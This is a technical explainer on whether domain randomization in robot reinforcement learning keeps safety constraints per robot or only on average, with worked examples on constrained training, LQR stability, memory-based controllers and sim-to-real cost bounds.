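# Does Domain Randomization Preserve Safety Constraints or Only Average Performance?

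## What is domain randomization, and what counts as satisfying a constraint?

Domain randomization is a way of training a robot's controller in simulation so that it also works on the physical machine. Engineers train the controller in thousands of simulated worlds, each with its own randomly chosen friction, masses and motor strength, hoping that the real robot will behave like one more variation. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto tool for moving controllers from simulation to hardware.

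Training with domain randomization maximizes average performance over all the randomized simulations. A safety requirement usually concerns the one robot that is deployed. For example, its legs must not strike each other, and its joints must not hit their stops. Whether maximizing the average also meets the requirement depends partly on physics and partly on what it means for a policy to "satisfy" a constraint, which people define in several different ways.

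### One robot and its simulator

The Unitree Go1 is a small four-legged robot that As and colleagues trained to follow commands for forward, sideways and turning velocity. Its controller is a policy, a function (here a neural network) that takes in sensor readings and returns an action many times a second. For legged robots, the action is typically a target angle for each joint, which a simpler low-level controller converts into motor torque.

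At every time step, the training program computes a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward for walking robots with three terms, based on how closely the robot tracks the commanded velocity, how little torque it uses, and how smoothly its actions change. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network by trial and error to raise the expected return.

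That reward does not protect the joints. Large joint motions can make the Go1's legs collide with one another even within the mechanical limits, which can cause falls or serious hardware damage. As and colleagues therefore assigned a cost of 1 to every time step in which any joint was past 75 percent of its limit, and 0 otherwise. They chose joint angles because the real robot measures them reliably.

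The simulator computes the robot's next state from its current state and action, using parameters such as the mass of each link and the friction of the floor. The nominal environment uses the designers' best single estimate of these parameters. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the simulator and the real robot respond to the same action. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this gap in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* by sending identical target trajectories to a simulated and a real arm, whose joints followed clearly different paths. Some of the gap comes from inaccurate parameter values. Some comes from effects the simulator has no parameters for, such as the gear backlash, wear and bending parts listed by Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. Motors often contribute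 too, because their available torque drops as they spin faster. Lee (2026) warns in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a policy trained in a simulator with full torque at every speed can learn to command motions the hardware cannot deliver.

### A training run, step by step

Researchers usually trace the name to Tobin and colleagues, who in March 2017 randomized textures, lighting and camera position rather than physics. Their object detector, trained only on crude rendered images, located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. That October, Peng and colleagues applied the idea to dynamics, with a robot arm pushing a puck across a table. Mordatch and colleagues had already planned motions for a small humanoid across an ensemble of physical models in 2015, and Antonova and colleagues had already randomized friction and delay for a gripper pivoting a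 tool.

In the puck experiment, Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters and set a randomization range for each. For example, link masses ranged from a quarter to four times their default, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times, and controller gains from half to double. The ranges and a rule for drawing from them define the training distribution $\mu$, and each draw $\xi$ from $\mu$ defines one simulated environment. The simplest rule draws every parameter uniformly from its range, and *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the most common. Peng and colleagues instead drew masses, damping, friction and gains on a logarithmic scale, so that halving a mass was as likely as doubling it.

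At the start of each episode, the program drew a new $\xi$ and held it fixed for the episode's 100 control steps, about four seconds. Only the control delay and the sensor noise changed from step to step. Current software can randomize at more points. The framework *UniLab* (2026), for example, applies some variations before the run starts, others at each environment reset, and others at intervals within an episode.

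The same policy then acts in many environments, and the learning algorithm updates its single set of weights from the pooled data. Each update in the puck experiment used a batch of 128 episodes. Training took some 8,000 updates and 100 million samples, or about eight hours on a 100-core cluster. The researchers then froze the policy and ran it on the real arm. Simulation has since become faster and needs less hardware. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *mjlab*, simulate thousands of humanoids in parallel on one graphics processor, and As and colleagues ran 200 million steps in under an hour on a single consumer card.

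In symbols, write $J_\xi(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\xi$. Domain randomization solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big], \qquad J_\xi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

and the engineers then deploy the result in the real environment, which has no guaranteed place in $\mu$. The policy does not receive $\xi$ as an input. It has to do acceptably across the whole range, or infer from recent motion what kind of environment it is in.

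Domain randomization worked for the puck task. A policy with memory succeeded in 89 percent of 28 real trials, a memoryless one in 67 percent of 12, and one trained without randomization in none of 10. Success meant that the puck was within 7 cm of the target when the episode ended. This criterion doesn't measure what the arm did before then, when most safety requirements apply.

### Putting the requirement into training

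The standard formal tool is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. The constrained version adds a cost $c$, a number charged for unsafe events, and a budget $d$, the most cost a policy may accumulate. The policy must maximize expected return subject to

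$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

When the cost is 0 or 1, the budget limits the fraction of time a policy can spend in the forbidden region. A policy that spends a fraction $D$ of its time there accumulates a cost of roughly $D/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 2 lets the Go1 keep at least one joint past the soft limit about 2 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues use this conversion to turn a tolerated probability into a budget.

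Engineers have two main ways to train a policy to limit the cost. The older way is to subtract the cost from the reward, so the policy maximizes $r - w\,c$ for a fixed weight $w$. This needs no new algorithm, but the weight has no physical meaning, and engineers don't know what level of cost it will produce until training ends. Kim and colleagues report that legged-robot controllers often need ten or more reward terms, and that tuning them often takes months.

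The alternative states the budget explicitly and lets the algorithm find the weight. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget, raises $\lambda$ if the cost is too high, and lowers it (never below zero) if there is room to spare. It works much like a thermostat. When reward and cost share a discount factor, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the value of a weighted sum of the two is just the weighted sum of their values. So at any given moment the policy is maximizing an ordinary penalized reward. What changes is that the engineer picks a budget in place of a weight.

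The practical importance of this is less clear than the algebra suggests. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 m. With the right weight, a plain penalty did about as well as their own constrained method in both safety and performance, but that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. A Lagrangian method performed similarly to theirs but was less safe. Kim and colleagues had earlier argued that Lagrangian training is often unstable and depends on the multiplier's starting value. They instead used a logarithmic barrier, which is a penalty that grows without limit as the cost nears the budget. They used this barrier to train six four-legged robots and one biped on three reward terms, adjusting one coefficient between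 robots.

Combining either approach with domain randomization is easy. The algorithm estimates the cost from the same pooled episodes as the return, and the requirement becomes the averaged constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] \le d.$$

A single multiplier responds only to that pooled number, which can stay within the budget while particular environments exceed it.

### Four meanings of "satisfied"

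Wachi and colleagues list seven ways to write a safety constraint, all for a robot in one environment. Domain randomization varies the environment, so a constraint must also specify which environments it covers. Four interpretations are enough for this report.

| The constraint holds... | Condition | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| on average over environments (averaged constraint) | $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}[C_\xi(\pi)] \le d$ | Some environments exceed the budget |
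| in expectation in each environment (per-environment constraint) | $C_\xi(\pi) \le d$ for every $\xi$ in the ranges | Some episodes exceed the budget |
| in every episode | $\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d$ with probability 1, for every $\xi$ | Unsafe steps within an episode, up to the budget |
| at every instant | $c_t = 0$ at every step with probability 1, for every $\xi$ | No event that the cost function covers |

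Each condition implies those above it but not those below it. The second and third rows differ more than they appear to. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) contains a toy problem in which one action earns a unit of reward and does a unit of damage, and the other ends the episode. If damage is limited to 5 units in every episode, the best policy takes the damaging action 5 times and then ends the episode. If damage is limited to 5 units in expectation, the best policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average 5 units of damage, but the second exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes and exceeds 10 in about one in seven.

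Sensor noise and outside pushes make probability 1 hard to reach, so a milder version of the episode-level requirement is often more realistic. This chance constraint requires the whole episode to be free of unsafe steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is related to expected cost because the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Mestres and colleagues use this bound to train on cumulative cost while aiming at a chance constraint, since optimizing the probability directly tended to stall learning. Their humanoid episodes last 500 steps, so guaranteeing this way that 95 percent of episodes are free of unsafe steps allows an average of only one unsafe step in 10,000. A policy can also meet the chance constraint while exceeding this limit. If it is unsafe in 1 percent of episodes, for all 500 steps each time, it meets the 95 percent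 requirement but averages 5 unsafe steps per episode.

Which reading a robot needs depends on what a single violation does. A collision, or a joint hitting its mechanical stop, can break something the first time, so it calls for the last row, on the robot actually deployed. If that isn't achievable, the next best option is a chance constraint with a small $\delta$. The Go1's 75 percent line is set short of the point of damage and brief crossings are tolerable, so a limit on expected cost is reasonable as long as it holds in the deployed robot's own environment. Foot slip is milder still, and Kim and colleagues constrain only its average speed. The first row by itself suits a rarer situation, a large fleet whose robots vary the way $\mu$ does and whose harms add up.

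Training often uses a weaker version of a constraint than the engineer wants. Kim and colleagues want joint position, velocity and torque limits to hold at every time step, which corresponds to a tolerated violation probability of zero. A policy that acts with some randomness can hardly meet that requirement, so they set a small positive tolerance and optimize discounted cumulative cost.

### Counting violations

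The term "violation rate" is ambiguous in the same way, because violations can be counted by time step, episode, environment or hardware trial. Suppose an engineer tests a policy in 50 simulated environments, with 20 episodes of 500 steps in each, and allows an average of 5 unsafe steps per episode. In one outcome, a joint exceeds its limit for a single step in every episode. In another, 49 environments have no violations, but in the last, which has a slippery surface, the joint exceeds its limit for 50 steps in every episode. Both outcomes contain 1,000 unsafe steps, or 0.2 percent of the total. The share of episodes with at least one violation, which is the measure Mestres and colleagues use, is 100 percent in the first outcome and 2 percent in the second. The number of environments over budget is zero in the first and one in the second.

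Hardware results often take another form. As and colleagues ran each Go1 policy for ten real trials and compared the estimated expected cost with the budget. This tests expected cost on one physical robot, which is the criterion in the second row of the table applied to a single environment. Ten trials are too few to show how often a rare collision would occur.

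## Can a policy keep within its limit on average and still break it on some robots?

Yes. Suppose engineers train a policy for a legged robot on ten simulated floors that differ only in friction, all equally likely, with a safety cost limit of $d = 25$. The policy's expected cost is 10 on nine of the floors and 150 on the most slippery one. The averaged constraint, $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}[C_\xi(\pi)] \le d$, applies only to the mean, (9 × 10 + 150)/10 = 24, so the policy satisfies it. If customers' floors vary the way the simulated ones do, about one robot in ten will have an expected cost six times the limit.

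### How much the average rules out

The average does put some limit on the exceptions. Costs are never negative, so nothing can offset an expensive environment except cheap ones, and those cannot go below zero. Let $p$ be the share of environments whose cost is at least $k$ times the budget. Those environments alone contribute at least $p\,k\,d$ to the average. The average is at most $d$, so $p\,k\,d \le d$, which gives

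$$\Pr_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi) \ge k\,d\big] \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

By Markov's inequality, a policy whose average cost is within the limit $d$ can reach twice that limit in at most half of the environments and ten times the limit in at most a tenth. Nothing stronger follows from the averaged constraint, because a policy whose cost is exactly $kd$ in a share $1/k$ of environments and zero elsewhere satisfies it.

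The inequality gives no useful bound at $k = 1$, the case engineers care about most. It limits how many environments go far over the budget, but not how many go over it at all. A policy with a cost of 25.2 in 99 percent of environments and zero in the rest averages 24.9, so it meets the average limit.

Engineers can restrict how many environments violate the limit by training against a much smaller budget than the one they need. To be sure that no more than 5 percent of environments reach a cost of 25, they must hold the average to 1.25. With ten equally likely environments, an average of 2.5 ensures that none exceeds 25, since each contributes a tenth of its cost to the average. The more environments there are, the smaller this average must be. When friction comes from a continuous range, any single value has zero probability, so no average above zero limits the cost at one particular value.

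All of this concerns robots that resemble random draws from $\mu$, and the one on the factory floor may not be such a draw.

### Where training puts the cost

Maximizing return under an averaged constraint tends to produce costs as lopsided as 10 and 150. Suppose that in the same example, full speed earns a return of 100 on every floor. A careful gait earns only 40, but it cuts the cost to 25 on the slippery floor and to zero on the others.

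| Behaviour | Cost on each ordinary floor | Cost on the slippery floor | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed everywhere | 10 | 150 | 24 | 100 |
| Careful on the slippery floor only | 10 | 25 | 11.5 | 94 |
| Careful everywhere | 0 | 25 | 2.5 | 40 |

All three behaviours meet the averaged constraint, so the solution is full speed everywhere, which has the highest return. At an average cost of 24, the Lagrange multiplier falls to zero and cost no longer affects training. A per-environment constraint would have excluded full speed on the slippery floor.

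Lowering the budget moderately may not reduce cost on the slippery floor. Suppose the engineers cut it to 20, so that training has to remove 40 units of cost across the ten floors. On the ordinary floors, slightly higher steps might reduce cost at a loss of 0.1 return per unit. On the slippery floor, switching to the careful gait gives up 60 return to save 125 units, or about 0.48 per unit. The policy therefore loses the least return by removing all 40 units from the nine floors that were already safe. Their cost drops from 10 to about 5.6 each, while the slippery floor stays at 150. Its cost starts to fall only when the budget drops below 15, the average when the other nine floors have zero cost.

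The same thing happens in general because a single multiplier gives safety cost the same weight in every environment. Training reduces this cost where doing so sacrifices the least return and leaves it where safe behaviour would sacrifice a lot of return. Those environments are likely to be the difficult ones, with slippery floors, heavy loads or weak motors.

The middle row of the table also assumes that the policy can behave differently on different floors. A policy without memory receives only the current sensor readings. If those readings are the same on dry and slippery floors, so are its actions, and only the top and bottom rows remain possible. Staying safe on the slippery floor then lowers average return by 60 points instead of 6. Memory would greatly reduce this loss in the example, but full speed everywhere would still be the best behaviour the averaged constraint permits.

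Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) warned in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* that average-case training can be unacceptable when safety depends on environments that carry little weight in the average.

### The same problem between episodes

A per-environment constraint would fix the problem in the ten-floor example, but it still averages over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it despite severe violations in a few episodes if most episodes have none.

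Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how much cost varies across episodes. They trained policies on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated problems for safe reinforcement learning, with a cost limit of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They did not use domain randomization, but episodes of the same task differed in their starting conditions, including the course layout in the navigation tasks. For each finished policy, they usually ran 100 new episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst tenth of episodes, which some training methods constrain directly.

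Their most striking policy controls HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that incurs a cost of 1 at every step above a speed limit. The policy was trained with a standard Lagrangian method, and its cost exceeded 250, ten times the budget, in 85 of 200 episodes. The costs fell into two separate clusters, one low and one very high. The policy also exceeded the budget on average, since those 85 episodes alone bring the mean cost to at least 106, over four times the budget. Training therefore failed to meet the averaged constraint, which is different from meeting it while some episodes still have very high costs.

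In two other results, policies stayed within the budget on average but far exceeded it in their worst episodes. On a navigation task called PointPush1, policies trained with the researchers' own method had a mean cost of 20, while the worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. Since an episode's cost can't be negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean. These policies are at that maximum (204 is above 200 because the mean is rounded), so nearly all of their cost came from a tenth of the episodes. On PointGoal1, another navigation task, constrained policy optimization had a mean of 19 and a worst tenth of 139.

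Neither set of policies was any good at its task, though. The average return was about zero on PointPush1 and 2.9 on PointGoal1, where three other algorithms earned about 25 but broke the mean budget. The closest example of a competent policy that meets the budget on average but breaks it in some episodes is a single training run on PointGoal1 with only one hazard. It earned a return of 28 and kept 90 of 100 episodes within the budget. Its ten worst episodes had an average cost of 41, which is a real violation but much milder than those in the other two sets.

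A lower cost limit during training sometimes removes the tail of high-cost results. In tests with one training run per setting, Tetteh and Fleming lowered the limit from 25 to 10 or 5 and obtained policies on HalfCheetah and on a hopping robot with zero cost in the worst tenth of results. On PointGoal1, they tried four kinds of stricter constraint, but return collapsed and cost in the worst tenth stayed above roughly 130. They suggest that the tail is controllable only where a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Every task with a controllable tail involved running, though, so some other difference between running and navigation could explain the result.

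### When a finite average protects every system

Averaging does offer protection in linear quadratic control, a standard test case in control theory. The system's next state is a linear function of its current state and the control input, plus noise. The cost is the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on the state and input, so it covers task error and effort as well as danger. If the controller doesn't stabilize the system, the state grows without bound and the cost is infinite.

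A system with a single number as its state shows the effect:

$$x_{t+1} = (a - k)\,x_t + w_t.$$

Here $a$ is a property of the robot, $k$ is the gain the designer chooses, and $w_t$ is noise with variance 1. If $a - k$ lies strictly between −1 and 1, the long-run mean square $v$ of the state satisfies $v = (a-k)^2 v + 1$, so $v = 1/(1-(a-k)^2)$. Otherwise $v$ is infinite.

Now randomize $a$ over the two values 0.8 and 2.6. A robot with $a = 0.8$ needs a gain between −0.2 and 1.8, and one with $a = 2.6$ needs a gain between 1.6 and 3.6, so any gain between 1.6 and 1.8 stabilizes both. Outside that range the average cost is infinite, so the gain that minimizes the average must lie inside it. Unlike in the example with the ten floors, a lower cost on one robot can't make up for instability on the other.

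If the two values are 0 and 2.2 instead, one robot needs a gain between −1 and 1 and the other needs a gain between 1.2 and 3.2. No gain stabilizes both robots, so the average is infinite whatever the designer chooses, and the designer learns this before deployment. In this scalar problem, two values of $a$ share a stabilizing gain exactly when they differ by less than 2.

The same holds for systems with many states. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that the average cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilize a set of systems that has nonzero probability. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the cost on any one of $M$ sampled systems never exceeds $M$ times the average. The same arithmetic capped the worst of the ten floors at 250. The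 paper also proves that if the systems are similar enough, none costs more than twice the average, however many are sampled.

In the proof, systems are "similar enough" only if the matrices that describe any two of them differ by at most two millionths. In the group's experiments, the method worked with much larger differences. It balanced a simulated pendulum whose mass and length each varied by 25 percent in either direction, and the group found no case where differences between systems made it fail, except when no common gain existed.

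This protection covers only stability. With $a$ at 0.8 or 2.6, the best common gain is 1.7, and the state's mean square is 5.3. A gain matched to either robot alone would reduce it to 1. Suppose the robot must keep its state between −5 and 5. With normally distributed noise, the state leaves that range at about 3 percent of time steps under the common gain and at fewer than one in a million under a matched gain, although both gains are stable and have a finite cost.

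### Finding the common controller

An infinite cost is useful only if the search algorithm takes it into account, and gradient methods have trouble with infinite values. The algorithm in the group's sample-efficiency paper leaves out the gradient of any system that the current controller fails to stabilize, so the systems that matter most have no influence on the next update. The algorithm worked in the experiments, but the paper does not prove that it converges.

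Their policy-gradient paper solves this with a discount factor. Even an unstable system has a finite cost if the discount is strong enough. The method starts with a strong discount, finds a good controller, weakens the discount a little, and repeats until there is no discount left. Fujinami and colleagues prove that, if the systems are similar enough, this ends with a controller that stabilizes every sampled system. On a real rotary pendulum, their randomized controller held the pendulum upright more often than a controller designed from rough parameter estimates alone.

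Stabilizing the sampled systems doesn't always stabilize the ones in between, so the choice of samples matters. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, draw new systems at every gradient step, which is closer to what robotics engineers do than reusing a fixed set. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with pole lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 m, they compared drawing eight new systems per step with reusing the same eight. New draws gave a lower average cost and less variation between runs, but took 22 percent more computing time. Their proof requires a narrow range of systems and a starting controller that already stabilizes every system in that range.

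*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) keeps each step small enough that every sampled system stays stable throughout the search. The method has to assume that a single gain can stabilize all the sampled systems and that the search starts from such a gain.

### When designing for the worst case works better

Robust control deals with the exceptions by choosing the controller with the best worst case over a set of possible systems. The sample-efficiency paper by Fujinami and colleagues compares it with domain randomization and certainty equivalence when the designer has run $N$ experiments on the real system. The designer uses the data to estimate the system's parameters and to draw a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true values. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Domain randomization minimizes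 the average cost over the region, and robust control minimizes the largest gap between the controller's cost and the lowest possible cost for any system in the region.

With plenty of data, the excess cost of all three methods shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but randomization and certainty equivalence achieve the best rate that any method can, up to a constant factor. The bound for robust control is larger. The researchers suspect that its pessimism really does increase its excess cost, but they haven't proved it.

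With little data, robust control has the better guarantee. In one example, the true $a$ is 1.05, the estimate is 1.01, and control effort is heavily penalized, so the controller designed for the estimate uses a small gain of 0.0424. With that gain, the true system multiplies its state by about 1.008 at every step and slowly diverges. A robust design over any range of $a$ within 0.3 to 1.8 that includes the true value keeps the multiplier below 0.97.

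The researchers could not prove the same guarantee for randomization, even though averaging over the same range would also rule out an unstable controller. The obstacle is a milder form of the problem with the ten floors. Over a wide region, the controller with the best average might perform very badly near the true system and well elsewhere. Their simulations were more encouraging. Over 500 repetitions on a system with three states, randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. After an initial period, randomization improved faster than robust control.

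Randomization is also more practical, because the robust problem is computationally hard to solve even for linear systems, whereas gradient methods for randomization extend to nonlinear ones. The comparison is therefore partly theoretical for a robot with a neural-network policy, but it suggests that designers should think about the worst case most carefully when they know least about the robot.

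### Why capped costs lose the protection

Robot safety costs are usually not quadratic. If the cost is 0 or 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. An environment in which the robot violates its limit at every step therefore adds at most 100 times that environment's weight to the average. With the Go1's budget of 2, the averaged constraint would let its joints stay past the soft limit all the time in 2 percent of environments, as long as they never crossed it in the others.

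In the scalar system, let $a$ be 0 in 99 percent of environments and 2.2 in the other 1 percent, and cap each environment's cost at 100. A gain of zero then has a cost of 1 in the common environments and 100 in the rare ones, for an average of 1.99. Without the cap, the average would be infinite for every gain, so the designer would know that no single gain works in both cases. With the cap, the average looks excellent even though one robot in a hundred diverges.

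Ending an episode when the robot falls can further lower the cap on that episode's cost, because the robot accumulates no cost after the fall. Engineers who do this need to add a penalty for the fall, and the size of that penalty determines how many falls can occur before the average exceeds the limit.

Discounting alone hides less instability when the cost has no cap. With a discount factor of 0.99, a quadratic cost still becomes infinite once the state grows by more than about 0.5 percent per step. A factor of 0.8 hides faster growth. A gain of 1.1 then gives a finite average cost over $a = 0$ and $a = 2.2$, even though the state grows by 10 percent per step in both cases. This is why Fujinami and colleagues remove the discount before they accept a controller.

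### What memory adds

No single gain works for both $a = 0$ and $a = 2.2$, but a controller that remembers one previous state does. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example in a shifted form, with $a = -1.1$ and $a = 1.1$. In the terms used here, the controller subtracts 1.1 times the current state and 0.21 times the previous one:

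$$x_{t+1} = (a - 1.1)\,x_t - 0.21\,x_{t-1} + w_t.$$

The factor $a - 1.1$ is either −1.1 or 1.1, so a single step pushes the state in opposite directions on the two robots. No fixed reaction to the current state works for both. But −1.1 and 1.1 have the same square, so without further correction the state on either robot is multiplied by 1.21 over two steps. Subtracting a fraction of the previous state therefore pulls the state back toward zero on both, and the controller doesn't need to work out which robot it is running on. In the long run, disturbances shrink by about 15 percent per step.

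A controller needs a longer memory when the randomized parameters vary more widely. When Fujinami and colleagues let the mass and length of a simulated pendulum vary from 0.5 to 5, the average cost over ten sampled systems fell substantially only once the controller used five states of history. No general formula gives the required length. For three or more systems, no finite sequence of arithmetic operations and comparisons can decide whether a single controller can stabilize them all. They therefore lengthen the memory step by step until the search for a controller succeeds.

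Linear memory of this kind also has limits. Suppose the unknown is the direction in which the motor pushes, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t + w_t$, where $b$ is either −1.1 or 1.1. No linear controller, with or without memory, stabilizes both systems, because any correction that helps one makes the other worse. A neural network with memory can represent a nonlinear policy that gives a push, measures which way the state moved, and acts accordingly. The first push may still go the wrong way, which matters if a single collision breaks something.

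Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing arm also did better with memory on real hardware, but the trials were few and measured task success rather than safety.

### How much return a policy with memory can lose

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved general bounds for policies with memory, without assuming linear dynamics. They consider $M$ simulated environments, one of which is identical to the real one, and a policy that uses everything it has observed so far to maximize average return over all of them. They use "sim-to-real gap" to mean how far this policy's return in the real environment falls below that of the best policy designed for that environment, although the term usually refers to the mismatch in physics.

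Their proof begins with the same averaging argument used for the cap on the ten floors. Suppose some policy loses at most $L$ in every environment. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most $L$. Losses cannot be negative, because no policy beats the best policy for a given environment. The randomized policy's loss in any one of the $M$ environments is therefore at most $ML$.

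It remains to find a policy with a small loss everywhere, and this is where memory comes in. If the environments are clearly distinguishable, a policy can test a few informative actions, rule out the environments that don't fit, and then behave optimally for the one that is left. The loss then grows only with the logarithm of the episode length $H$, raised to the third power. If some environments are nearly identical, the bound is

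$$O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right),$$

where $D$ is the longest expected time needed to get from any state to any other. The worst possible loss is $H$, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can avoid a loss of order $\sqrt{DMH}$ in the worst case. Without memory, the loss can keep growing in proportion to $H$.

These results explain why randomization with memory can work, but they provide little information about a particular robot. With ten environments, $D = 10$, and the formula's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound drops below the trivial value $H$ only after about 1.7 million steps, which is more than nine hours at 50 actions per second.

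The bounds also limit lost return, not safety cost. A policy that tests the floor before it adapts may break its limit during the test, even if it loses little return over the whole episode. The proofs assume that the robot can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average, which a robot with a broken leg can't do. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the loss can again grow in proportion to $H$. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to irreversible damage, which is what safety constraints most often exist to prevent.

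When the simulated environments form a continuous range, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability that training draws an environment close to the real one. A probability of 1 percent makes the term a hundred times larger, and if the probability is zero, there is no bound.

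## What happens when the real robot differs from every simulated one?

A policy can stay within its budget in every simulated environment and still exceed it on the real robot. Averaging does not cause this failure. A per-environment constraint would have caught the violation in the ten-floor example because the slippery floor was one of the simulated floors, but it cannot catch a violation that occurs only under physics the simulator never produces.

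### A three-state example

As and colleagues construct a tiny decision problem in which this happens. A robot starts in state 0 and chooses action $a_1$ or $a_2$. Either action moves it at random to state 1 or state 2, where it stays forever. Each step in state 1 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and each step in state 2 gives neither. To maximize return, the robot must therefore reach state 1 as often as the cost budget allows.

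In simulation, $a_1$ leads to state 1 with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/2$. On the real robot, both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the discount factor is 0.9. A robot that lands in state 1 then accumulates a cost of 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9, so the expected cost of an action is 9 times its probability of leading to state 1. The budget is 5.4.

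| Action | Chance of state 1 in simulation | Simulated cost | Chance of state 1 in reality | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| $a_2$ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Both actions meet the budget in simulation, and $a_1$ has the higher return, so training selects $a_1$. On the real robot, $a_1$ has a cost of 6.3, a sixth over the budget, and only $a_2$ is safe. Any policy that picks $a_1$ with probability $q > 0$ is also unsafe, because its real cost is $5.4 + 0.9q$.

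All the simulated environments in this example are identical, so the average cost equals the cost in each one. A per-environment constraint therefore permits the same policy as the averaged constraint, and changing $\mu$ has no effect.

Suppose the engineers add the real physics as a second environment and use it in half of the episodes. The average cost becomes $4.95 + 0.9q$, and the averaged constraint allows $q = 0.5$, which gives a cost of 5.85 on the real robot. This remaining violation does come from averaging. A per-environment constraint would remove it by forcing $q$ to zero, but such a constraint is useful only once the simulated environments include one that resembles the real robot.

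The construction works for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, so even a very small error in the simulator can cause a violation, though the violation is then small too. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the policy exceeds its budget by about 2 percent.

As and colleagues also set the budget so that $a_1$ uses all of it in simulation. If $a_1$ had left 0.9 of the budget unused, the policy would have been safe. Their choice is fairly realistic, because constrained training tends to use up the budget whenever riskier behavior earns more return.

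### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues prove a limit on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one. Write $p_\xi$ for the dynamics of a simulated environment, meaning the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and $p^*$ for the real dynamics. Their Lemma 4.1 is

$$C_{p^*}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] \;+\; \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\xi,\pi}}\big[D_W(p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\big].$$

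The left side is the expected cost on the real robot. The right side starts with the average simulated cost, which is what the averaged constraint keeps within the budget. Everything after the plus sign measures the effect of the mismatch between simulator and reality:

- $D_W(p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real distribution of the next state, after the same action in the same state. If each distribution were a pile of sand, it would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counted as the amount moved times the distance. In the example, 0.1 of the probability has to move from state 2 to state 1, which are one unit apart, so the distance is 0.1.
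- $d_{\xi,\pi}$ is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state and action in simulation. It gives more weight to errors in situations the policy often enters, and none to errors in situations it never enters.
- $L_C$ is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the expected total future cost on the real robot can change when the state changes by one unit. It does not describe the cost of a single step. In the example, a robot that starts in state 1 pays 10 in total and one that starts in state 2 pays nothing, so $L_C = 10$.
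- $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ adds up the effect of errors over the whole episode. It is 9 here.

The simulated and real dynamics differ only in state 0, where the robot spends its first step. That step makes up a tenth of the discounted time. The mismatch term is therefore 9 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the bound is 5.4 + 0.9 = 6.3. The real cost is also exactly 6.3, so the lemma's bound cannot be tightened in general.

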